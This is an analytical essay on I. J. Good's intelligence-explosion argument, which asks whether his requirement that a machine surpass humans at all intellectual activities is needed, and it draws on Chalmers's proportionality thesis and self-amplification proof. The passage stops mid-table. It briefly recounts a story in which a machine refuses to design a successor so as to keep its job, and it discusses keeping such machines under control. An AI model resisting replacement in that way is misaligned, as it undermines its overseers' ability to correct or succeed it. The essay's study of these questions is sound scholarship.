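# The role of the generality premise in Good's ultraintelligent machine argument

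## Good's argument and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine

An intelligence explosion is a sequence of machines, each designing a more capable successor, that leaves human ability far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its name and its best-known argument. He started from an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good inferred that an explosion would follow. Later writers have often restated the argument, some keeping the word "all", some dropping it, and some moving it from the start of the argument to the end.

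Good (1916–2009) trained as a mathematician at Cambridge and became one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with new evidence. MacTutor's biography, *Irving John Good*, describes how he came to computing. In May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked under Alan Turing and talked with him about machine intelligence and automatic chess. He later helped to specify the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, and produced more than half the theory for its use. After the war he worked on a computer project at Manchester, spent eleven years at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and consulted for IBM for a few weeks. When the 1965 paper appeared, he held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He moved to Virginia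 in 1967 and, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), advised Stanley Kubrick that year on the science in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### The passage of 1965

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Most of the paper concerns how a brain, or a machine modelled on one, might store memories and meanings. The argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long and comes at the start of the second section.

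Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore outperform every person at every intellectual activity. A machine that beat every mathematician at mathematics but wrote poor essays would not qualify, nor would one that beat most people at everything but lost to the best engineers at engineering. The word "far" requires a wide margin, but Good does not specify how wide. He compares the machine with individual people, not with a team or a research institute.

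In the second sentence, Good counts the design of machines among these intellectual activities and concludes that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". He does not define "better", but the rest of the sentence suggests that he means "more intelligent". He says there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Earlier in the paper, he says that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later generations of machines, and he declines to guess on what principles.

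A few lines later, Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not consider this a great obstacle, because such a machine could instead gradually add new equipment to itself until it had changed "out of all recognition". The process he had in mind could therefore involve one machine that keeps improving itself or a series of machines that each design the next. Both are now usually called recursive self-improvement.

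In the third sentence, Good concludes that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thus expected people to learn the method of control from the machine. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that quotations of the passage often omit this condition. The MacTutor biography omits it, and so do Good's own conclusions at the end of the paper. There he judges it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine will be built within the twentieth century, and says it will be the last invention people need to make because of the coming explosion. The word "all" does not reappear there either.

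Good's 1965 paper mentions the possibility that the human race will become redundant. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should perhaps be replaced with "extinction". His friend and former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy of the note.

Good also uses the definition to estimate the machine's value. One published estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more than that, "although the sign is uncertain", and suggested a value of one "megakeynes", a million times that of Keynes. This argument depends on the word "all" in the definition. A machine that surpassed engineers only at engineering might be worth more than Keynes, but its value would not follow from the definition.

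### The machine Good had in mind

The definition sets no condition on how the machine works, but the rest of the paper describes a particular kind of machine whose design makes it general.

Good assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network, made of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. It would be "ultraparallel", with many units working at once, perhaps linked by tiny short-range radios. An ordinary computer would be available for the more formal operations. If the designers chose the network's parameters well and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs, it would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would be like teaching a child. He thought the teaching would be easier if the machine were something of a robot, because a robot's activities are concrete.

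Good thought the machine would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and so that it could later teach the instructor. People would also want translations from it, and perhaps "fine prose and poetry at high speed". He suggested more tentatively, without developing the idea, that natural language may be an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. If so, a machine could hardly be good at science without being good at language.

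Good thought a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and the sounds of speech was more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. He concluded that most of the struggle would be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

In this picture, people build a machine that can learn, not one meant specifically for designing machines, and engineering is one of the subjects they teach it. Good's essay "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence" (1962), which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, gives the order of events more plainly. People first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would bring it to the level of the baby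 Newton or better. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was itself constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. In a passage of the same essay that Barrat quotes, Good also says such machines would make useful political and economic suggestions.

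All this is Good's forecast of the most likely way to build the machine. He did not argue that it was the only way, and in his conclusions he allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might not use a vast neural network.

### The reply to Bowden

Good makes the same assumption in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had produced a general book on computers. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that the remark showed how highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

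Good conceded that a machine "capable only of ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical. But if such a machine could be built, he thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could exhibit ultraintelligence. Having a child instead produces a mind within the usual human range, and spending more cannot take it far beyond that range. Good assumed that a machine has no such limit, and the return on the investment comes from its abilities above human level.

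Good offered no calculation for the doubling. His paper does roughly estimate a different cost: at ten dollars per artificial neuron, about a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a thousandth of a Keynes, or a hundred million pounds. The doubling is therefore best read as a hunch about scaling up a general machine. It starts from a machine with the ordinary range of human abilities, rather than a single skill, and the extra money is supposed to make that machine better than people at all of them.

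### The lecture of 1959

Good had made a version of the argument some years earlier, from a different starting point. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture he gave at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958. Its main subject was the perceptron, a learning network of artificial neurons proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good describes the intelligence explosion near the end, after he guesses that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5.

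In the lecture, Good argues that once people have designed a machine that is "good enough", perhaps at a cost of 100 million dollars, they can put it to work designing an even better one. He says an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point. People will hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and will no longer need to work. Whether this leads to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race depends, in his view, on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

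In 1959, Good applied the word "all" to the problems that people would pass to machines once the explosion was under way. The first machine needed only to be good enough, which in context means good enough at designing a better machine. Good did not compare it with the cleverest human or say what else it could do. In 1965, he applied "all" to the abilities of the first machine itself, which must surpass people at every intellectual activity to start the process.

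Two words in a lecture are weak evidence of what Good had in mind. The machine he pictured in 1958 may well have been as general as the one he pictured in 1965. He was talking about artificial brains throughout the lecture, and he guessed that efficient ones would combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks, a division roughly like that between the conscious and the unconscious mind. But only the later paper made the machine's generality a condition of the argument.

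At the end of the lecture, Good said that a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful until it is somewhere near to the critical size". In that case the world would go almost at once from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers, which he expected to lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

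The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same expression about a related threshold. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes lectures von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He said that the process by which automata build other automata is "degenerative" below a critical size but "can become explosive" above it, with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Good mentions von Neumann in his lecture only in connection with getting reliable results from unreliable components, so it is unclear whether he took the phrase from him. Von Neumann's threshold was a level of complexity that he tied directly to the ability to build, whereas Good tied his to general usefulness. If Good was right, a machine able to design its successor would probably be useful for many other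 things by the time it appeared, though he did not draw this connection.

### General and narrow abilities

The difference between the two versions depends on a distinction between general and narrow ability. A system has general ability to the extent that it does well across many kinds of intellectual task, including kinds it has not met before. A narrow ability covers one task or a small family of related ones. This distinction is a matter of degree, and it is separate from how well a system does a given task. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at long division but can do little else.

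Chess was the standard example in Good's day. Some of the first AI researchers believed that whoever discovered the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck object, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, that many brilliant chess players are not otherwise exceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Good saw that a machine's success could be narrow even within chess, since a program might beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap. He called this "a hollow victory" and proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game so that memorised openings would not help.

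A later case comes closer to machine design. In the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1 to help configure orders for new computer systems. By 1986, according to the account Muehlhauser cites, R1 was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year. It was an "expert system", a program built for one specialised purpose, in this case a small part of the work of putting computers together. Configuring an order is a long way from inventing a better computer, and people disagree about whether machine design as a whole could ever be a narrow ability like R1's.

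Good's argument can start from either of two assumptions. The *generality premise*, which Good wrote into his 1965 definition, is that the machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. The weaker *design-only premise* is that the machine surpasses humans at designing machines. Such a machine might be good or bad at other activities, such as translation or economics.

After his definition, Good mentions only one intellectual activity, the design of machines. What, then, does the word "all" contribute to his argument? And if a machine surpassed people only at designing machines, how much of his conclusion would remain: the intelligence explosion, human intelligence left far behind, and the last invention that anyone need make?

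## What the claim of generality does in the argument

Good's passage is short because it leaves some of its steps unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. A machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore the machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. People designed the machine.
5. Therefore the machine can design one better than itself.
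6. That machine can design a better one still, and so on, which is an intelligence explosion.
7. The explosion leaves human intelligence far behind.
8. Therefore people need never invent anything again, provided that they can keep the machine under control.

Good assumes that people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and he gives no reason why it could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one when he restates the argument in *The Singularity* (2010).

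The generality premise is the first step of the argument. One can find out what it contributes by replacing it with the design-only premise and checking which later steps still follow.

### Superiority at machine design

The generality premise covers many activities, such as proving theorems, translating poems and planning a hospital's budget. Good uses only one of them, designing machines, to conclude that the machine is a superior designer. That conclusion would be just as secure if the machine could not translate poems. With the design-only premise, the argument starts at the third step.

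*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report that treats AI as a collection of services, restates Good's argument in this weaker form. In Drexler's paraphrase, AI systems might outperform people "in the task of AI development", and he uses Good's own words for the conclusion that better machines and an explosion would follow.

The design-only premise does not specify how the machine acquired its skill. The machine could be a general learner of the kind Good described, because any machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design, but it could also be much narrower.

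### How a machine could improve on itself

A superior designer cannot always design something superior to itself. The best clockmaker in the world makes the best clocks but cannot thereby make a better clockmaker. Chalmers avoids this problem by relying on the fact that people designed the machine.

Suppose that one can rank all machines on a single scale, and that the best machine people can design scores 2. The first machine scores at most 2, since people designed it. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine that scores more than 2 and is therefore better than the first. This argument requires only that the first machine be better than its makers at designing machines, whatever its ability at translation or economics.

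"Out-design" must mean reaching designs that people could not reach. A machine that produced the same designs as the best engineers in a tenth of the time would be a better designer in one sense, but its best design would still score 2. Chalmers avoids this problem by not counting extra speed as extra intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) makes a similar point with an example adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge: a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

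Good's definition also compares the machine with individuals, but a large project would build it, with computers to help. Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working in very close partnership might perform the best intellectual feats. He thought the results by about 1980 would attract large grants for further work. A machine could far surpass each engineer on such a project and still be a worse designer than the whole project with its computers, in which case it might be unable to improve on itself. Both premises have this problem, and both need the added condition that the machine is a better designer than the project that built it.

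The argument also makes an assumption about how intelligence is measured. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) proposes a measure on which no machine can design a more intelligent one, provided that the designer knows its successor's code and knows that the successor's mathematical beliefs are true. The measure uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. Under these assumptions, each successor ranks below its designer. A descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the chain of designs must end too. The paper leaves open whether this limit applies when several machines design a successor together.

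This measure is far from what Good meant by intelligence, and it relies on a strong assumption about what the designer knows. Good's machine would be a network that learns from experience, and its makers need not know whether everything it comes to believe is true. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that a good enough designer can always build a better machine, since whether one can depends on how "better" is measured.

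### What a better machine is better at

Good does not say what his "even better machines" are better at. A successor that is better at everything is also a better designer, so it can continue the process. But if it is better only at some other task, such as translation, it may be unable to design anything, and the process can stop at once.

The generality premise describes only the first machine, so it supports conclusions about the successor only indirectly. Designing a machine that designs machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at that too. The argument therefore relies implicitly on the word "all" a second time.

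The design-only premise gives the same result only if "designing machines" includes designing machines that can themselves design machines. Read loosely, the premise could apply to a machine that is better than engineers at designing bridges, engines and circuits but worse at designing its own replacement. Such a machine would be very useful, but it would not start an intelligence explosion.

Walsh uses this distinction against Chalmers, arguing that being intelligent at a task differs from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. A system may learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the learning algorithm behind its success. His example was deep learning in 2016. Larger neural networks and more data had made programs much better at recognising speech and objects, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and people still had to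 make those improvements. He adds that people, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

This is a good objection to anyone who expects high scores on a set of ordinary tasks to lead to an intelligence explosion, but it has less force against Good's definition. Improving learning algorithms is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would surpass them at this one. One can doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but it would have this ability by definition. A defender of the design-only premise can give the same answer by counting the improvement of learning algorithms as part of machine design.

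The argument must still get from one improvement to a series. Chalmers says that "by similar reasoning" the next machine can also design one more intelligent than itself. The original reasoning relied on two facts: people designed the first machine, and the first machine is a better designer than people. For similar reasoning to apply to the successor, the first machine must have designed the successor, and the successor must be a better designer than the first machine. The first condition is met, but on the second, the argument has so far shown only that the successor ranks higher in intelligence.

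If machines are ranked by overall intelligence, a higher-ranked machine is not necessarily better at designing machines. Chalmers allows that more intelligent systems "need not be better designers", so he explicitly assumes a link between intelligence and design ability, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Good's argument still needs this assumption even though his definition requires the first machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities. That machine could build a successor that is much better at physics but slightly worse at design. The successor could rank higher overall and still be unable to design a more intelligent machine.

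A ranking by design ability alone avoids this difficulty, because a higher-ranked machine is by definition a better designer. If better designers can always design machines that rank higher still, each successor can design a better designer than itself. The narrow measure is therefore more useful than the general one for keeping the series going.

Even if each machine designs a better one without end, the total improvement may be small. Suppose people score 1 at design and build a machine that scores 2, a gain of 1. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and none reaches 3. Walsh uses the same pattern to argue that a system could improve itself infinitely often and still stay below a fixed limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. These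 returns are the further improvement a machine gets by using its intelligence to develop better computers, algorithms and designs. His version of Good's thesis starts from a "sufficiently advanced" machine, not from one that surpasses people at everything. Neither the generality premise nor the design-only premise determines how large the returns on reinvestment are.

### Human intelligence left far behind

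The claim that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind covers much more than engineering. Good's generality premise already assumes much of this conclusion, because the word "all" means that the first machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. That would be true even if the machine never designed anything, and the explosion could only widen the lead.

With the design-only premise, the explosion produces machines that far surpass people at design, but a separate argument is needed to show that they would surpass people at anything else. *Another type of intelligence explosion*, a 2014 forum post, distinguishes a "gain of aptitude" explosion, in which a system becomes much better at something it can already do, from a "gain of function" explosion, in which a narrow system acquires abilities in other domains. A series of ever better designers is a gain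 of aptitude. It would have to lead to a gain of function for machines to surpass people at medicine or diplomacy as well.

Chalmers notes that people care about an intelligence explosion because of particular abilities, such as the ability to do science, create weapons or bring about peace. He considers it a substantive question whether these abilities would grow along with the one that drives the explosion, even if that one is called intelligence. The generality premise makes this question easy to miss because it assumes that the first machine has all these abilities.

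The meaning of "far" also depends on how intelligence is measured. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence on one scale is linear on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers concedes that his own argument will almost certainly fail under some rescaled measure. A lead of a thousand points is meaningless unless we know what the points measure. The claim is easier to assess if it says that machines would solve many important problems that people could not.

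### The last invention

Good writes "thus" before his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, as if the claim followed from the intelligence explosion. Given the generality premise, most of the claim follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine alone. Inventing is an intellectual activity, so such a machine is better at it than any person, and people could leave inventing to it even if it never built a successor.

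A single machine that was very expensive to build and run could not work on every problem at once, so people might still need to invent whatever it did not get to. The intelligence explosion would remove that need by producing a series of better and cheaper machines.

Good's definition also leaves open whether the machine could take up activities that do not exist yet. Drexler observes that Good defined his machine by its competence, whereas people often call a child intelligent because of how well the child learns. Competence and learning go together in people, but an AI system can be competent without being able to learn, because developers commonly train a system and then release it as fixed software. Such a machine could surpass everyone at every activity of its day and still be unable to take up a new one. It would be the last invention only if learning counts among the intellectual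 activities it excels at. The word "all" can cover learning but does not make this explicit.

The design-only premise supports the more modest claim that people need never design another machine. People would still have to think of vaccines, mathematical proofs and constitutions, which are not machines. Good's condition about control also becomes harder to meet, because he expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. That takes some understanding of people and an ability to explain things to them. A machine that surpasses people only at design may lack both, whereas an ultraintelligent machine has them by definition.

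### Three design-only machines

To illustrate these differences, suppose each machine is scored on the kind of design it does and on everything else, with people scoring 1 on both. An ultraintelligent machine must score well above 1 on both. Now consider three machines that each score 2 at design and 0.1 at everything else.

One of the machines only improves the layout of computer chips. It arranges the components of its own chip better than any engineer could, and its successor runs the same layout program on the improved chip. The successor is faster and may find slightly better layouts because it can try more of them, but it has no new methods for designing machines, so its scores stay roughly the same.

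Another machine designs machines that are better at design. Suppose that each can design one with twice its own design score, just as people, who score 1, designed the first machine, which scores 2. The design scores then run 2, 4, 8, and the tenth machine scores 1,024. The score for everything else stays at 0.1, because each machine improves only the design ability of the next.

The remaining machine can design a specialist for any task. It is a poor translator, but it can design a translation machine that scores 2, and it can do the same for medicine, law or physics. Suppose its specialists always score as high at their tasks as it does at design. "Any task" includes machine design, so it can also design better designers, and its design score doubles in the same way. The table combines the machine with its specialists and gives the design score first.

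| Machine | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-layout machine | 2 and 0.1 | 2 and 0.1 | 2 and 0.1 | 2 and 0.1 |
| Designer of designers | 2 and 0.1 | 4 and 0.1 | 8 and 0.1 | 1,024 and 0.1 |
| Designer of specialists, with its specialists | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 | 1,024 and 1,024 |

The doubling is an assumption, and if the gains shrank, the numbers would level off. But the three machines started with identical scores and had completely different outcomes. "Surpasses people at designing machines" describes all three, so the phrase is too vague to serve as a premise until we specify which machines such a machine can design.

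The chip-layout machine could still contribute to an intelligence explosion by helping people. Faster chips help researchers build better AI systems, some of which may help improve chip-layout programs. In an online debate with the AI theorist Yudkowsky in late 2008, the economist Hanson described tools that "aid" the improvement of other tools, and noted that these relations can form cycles. In the chip case, the cycle can speed up progress, but it depends on human researchers. It therefore differs from the process Good described, in which each machine designs the next.

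### Generality by delegation

The machine that designs specialists falls far short of Good's definition by itself, because it is worse than people at almost everything, but together with the machines it can design, it surpasses people at every activity. It achieves generality by delegating, as a firm can offer legal advice without its founder knowing any law. The word "all" is still part of the argument, but it now applies to what the machine can make instead of what it can do.

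Good evidently did not require a single device to do all of the ultraintelligent machine's work. He thought the machine might as well have a multimillion-dollar installation for retrieving information in addition to an ordinary computer.

Drexler builds on the same idea. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he argues that software can have this ability without any one program being good at everything. Learning to program and programming a machine are different kinds of achievement for a person, but for a computer system both add a capability, and the part that builds the new capability need not change. In his model, separate services propose, design, implement, criticise and test products, and the general capacity belongs to the whole pool of services.

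Chalmers makes a related point about abilities that do not grow with design ability. He says it is not very plausible that better designers would be happier, but somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. Likewise, better designers might be only slightly better at science or diplomacy themselves but much better at creating systems that are good at them.

To delegate translation to a program it designs, a machine must be able to tell a good translation from a bad one, or at least find a test that can. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum post from 2014, lists "an entity that was very good at programming specific sub-programs" as one way to build an effective generalist. It then warns that such a skill might require a general understanding of problems, which would already be close to general intelligence. If so, the example's score of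 0.1 for everything else is unrealistic, because it may be impossible to separate that programming skill from general intelligence.

The specialists must also work together. The post imagines three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and takes a machine's power to be the product of its scores. A machine scoring 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, as does one scoring 5, 100 and 5. The post then supposes that combining the two in one brain gives scores of only 21, 21 and 5. The combined machine is more balanced, but its power is 2,205, less than either had alone. These numbers are invented, and separate machines that exchange results might lose less than two abilities combined in one system. But the example shows that a full set of specialists need not add up to an effective generalist.

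A commenter on the post illustrates the difficulty with an expedition like Columbus's. Someone has to decide how much time to spend raising money at court, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists can answer questions within their own fields, but the decision depends on weighing their answers against each other. The designer could try to build a specialist in coordination, but it would need a working grasp of every field it coordinated, and so would look much like a general intelligence.

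Someone must also choose which specialists to build. Another commenter imagines an intelligence that excels at creating specialised intelligences but is terrible at deciding what they should aim for. People could make those choices, as in Drexler's model, where human goals guide the development of new services. The system would then surpass people at every task they set it, but people would still choose the tasks. Good's definition is stricter, because choosing which problems are worth solving is surely an intellectual activity too.

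### The price of the stronger premise

The word "all" in the generality premise makes Good's conditional claim safer, because it leaves fewer possible counterexamples. "If a machine surpasses people at everything, an explosion follows" covers fewer machines than "if a machine surpasses people at machine design, an explosion follows". Any machine that meets the first condition also meets the second, but not the other way round. The chip-layout machine is therefore a counterexample only to the second statement.

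Requiring generality also makes the condition harder to meet. A machine counts as ultraintelligent only when its weakest ability has passed the best human's, so the date it qualifies depends on the last ability to reach that level. Improvement depends on design ability, which may reach it much earlier. In the example, the tenth designer of designers is 1,024 times as good as people at design and still does not qualify, because it is bad at everything else. An observer who waited for an ultraintelligent machine would conclude that the explosion had not started. With the designer of specialists, the observer might see an ultraintelligent machine only late in the explosion, as a product of the process it was supposed to start.

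Walsh and Chalmers disagree about whether an explosion is likely, but both question the human level as a starting point. Walsh asks whether the tipping point is average intelligence or that of the smartest person ever, and sees no reason why either should be special, though he accepts that some other level might be. Chalmers notes that in principle a system with overall intelligence far below the human level could start the process, if it could improve itself or design more intelligent successors. He adds that people are the clearest example of a system with this ability, and that it is not obvious that any less intelligent system will have it.

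Drexler argues that setting the condition too high is dangerous in practice, because the assumption that an explosion must wait for agents capable of autonomous, open-ended self-improvement has encouraged scepticism and complacency. He objects more to the idea of a single self-improving agent than to the word "all", but a similar worry applies to "all", since people who watch for a machine that can do everything may pay too little attention to the automation of particular research tasks.

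Watching only design ability would have the opposite weakness. *Another type of intelligence explosion* warns that a narrow system could gain abilities in new domains without setting off any alarm, because it might still be worse than an average person in each. One commenter suggests giving every AI system regular, simple tests across many domains, as well as looking for sudden jumps in its special field.

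How much it matters that Good requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and not only at designing machines, depends on how long after design ability the other abilities arrive. If people build a general learner, as Good expected, a machine that designs better than its makers will soon surpass people at the other activities too, so waiting for full generality before raising the alarm would cause only a short delay. But if design ability comes years before the others, the intelligence explosion could be well advanced before any machine met Good's definition.

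## Chalmers's version without general intelligence

In "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a section of his 2010 paper, Chalmers gives a version of the argument in which the machine has to surpass people at only one ability, such as programming. How closely other abilities follow design ability is a separate premise in this version. Chalmers develops this version from a simpler one, in which intelligence is still a single quantity.

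### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

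"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. All three premises assume there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build any.

This version already drops Good's requirement that the machine surpass people at all intellectual activities. An AI+ has a higher overall score than the most intelligent person, and it could have that score while writing worse poems than many people do. Chalmers therefore has to assume that there is an overall score. Good did not, because a machine that beats everyone at every activity ranks first however the activities are weighted, whereas a machine that beats people at most activities and loses at a few ranks first only under some weightings.

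For the first premise, Chalmers argues that people will be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since a better learning algorithm or a longer period of learning should give a better system. Copying a brain in software is not extendible, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

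The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers labels the first AI+ as AI₁, its creator as AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them as δ. Each later machine, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, must exceed its creator by at least δ. The step from each machine to the next relies on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

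Chalmers regards the proportionality thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument. His main support for it is the gap between what Alan Turing and an average person could design, which the philosopher David Thorstad finds weak support, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's work. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on his paper and calls it "a mild disappointment" that none focused on the thesis. He thinks the success of his arguments may largely depend on it.

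### Why Chalmers drops intelligence

Many psychologists believe that people have a general intelligence, called *g*, which correlates with many mental abilities. Others deny that there is any such single thing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Chalmers cites, considers *g* a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real in people, abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate in machines. Chalmers therefore wanted an argument that did not depend on there being such a thing as intelligence.

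In *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, a post on his philosophy blog, Danaher (2012) takes this route and calls the debate over *g* a red herring. He writes that whether a truly general capacity exists "matters not", provided that people can create machines with some self-amplifying capacity.

Chalmers set out to avoid a dispute about whether intelligence is a single quantity. His solution also removes the need for a separate assumption, that a machine will surpass people at every activity, because one capacity is enough to drive the explosion. Danaher does not reduce the requirement to one capacity. The machine at the start of his explosion has "human level cognitive capacities", and he says the label "general" helps to distinguish it from programs that are highly competent in a narrow domain.

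In place of intelligence, Chalmers uses two capacities, G and H. G drives the explosion, and H is something people care about. He assumes that:

- G is *self-amplifying*, which means that an increase in G brings an at least proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G;
- people can create systems with more G than they have themselves;
- a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

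Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is some specific reasoning ability. He finds it reasonable to think that people can create better programmers than themselves, and that those programmers could create better ones still. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H, so nobody had to ask how the two were connected.

### The proof

Chalmers introduces *parameters* to make the argument exact. A parameter assigns a positive number to every system that can think, and it measures a capacity if systems with more of that capacity always get higher numbers. G and H are both parameters.

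He then defines a parameter, G′ ("G prime"), for the ability to create systems with G. A system's G′ is the highest G score among the systems it could create. If G is programming ability, people's G′ is the score of the best programmer they could build.

Two definitions describe how one parameter can follow another:

- G *strictly tracks* H if a system with more G always has more H in at least the same proportion. If one system has 10% more G than another, it has at least 10% more H.
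- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G that guarantees it. The amount of G needed may be enormous.

G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system if that system can create another with more G than it has, and if G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from it. A system is downstream if a chain of creations leads to it from the starting system and G increases at each step. The requirement that G strictly tracks G′ is the proportionality thesis restricted to a single capacity.

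The argument now needs only two premises, that G is self-amplifying relative to people and that G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from people. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H both far exceed human levels.

Suppose people score 100 at programming and the best programmer they can build scores 110. Their G is then 100 and their G′ is 110. They build this machine, AI₁, which has 1.1 times their G. By strict tracking, AI₁ must also have at least 1.1 times their G′, which is 121. AI₁ can therefore build AI₂ with a score of at least 121. By the same step, AI₂ can build a machine that scores at least 133.1.

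Here δ is the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀) instead of a difference, and AI₀ stands for people. Strict tracking gives G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀). People created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁). Repeating the step n times gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀), and because δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes any given level. By loose tracking, H does too.

The explosion in G follows from the first premise alone, which is a precise form of the design-only premise. It removes the vagueness of "surpasses people at designing machines", because G′ covers only the design of systems that have G. The chip-layout machine fails this test. The designer of designers can pass it, so only the second premise remains in doubt for that machine.

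### How many generations it takes

The number of generations depends on δ. If G rises by 10% each generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Because δ is a ratio, these increases compound. If each machine instead added a fixed amount equal to 10% of the human level, the same increase would take 990 generations.

H may take longer. In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold increase in H needs a thousandfold increase in G, which takes 73 generations at 10% per generation. But loose tracking also permits much weaker links. If H starts at 1 and gains one point whenever G rises tenfold, it will reach 100 after about 2,400 generations. The second premise would still be true, but the explosion in H might come too late to matter to anyone alive when G took off.

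Chalmers acknowledges that returns may diminish. A 10% increase in intelligence might produce only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 1.21 times its starting value, which is what two generations of steady 10% gains would give. Strict tracking rules this pattern out, since it requires a 10% increase in G to produce at least a 10% increase in G′.

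Gains can also shrink without the total levelling off. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any limit. The middle row of the table applies the same pattern to percentages, so each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number. All the figures are multiples of the starting value.

| Gain in each generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | 49th | Limit |
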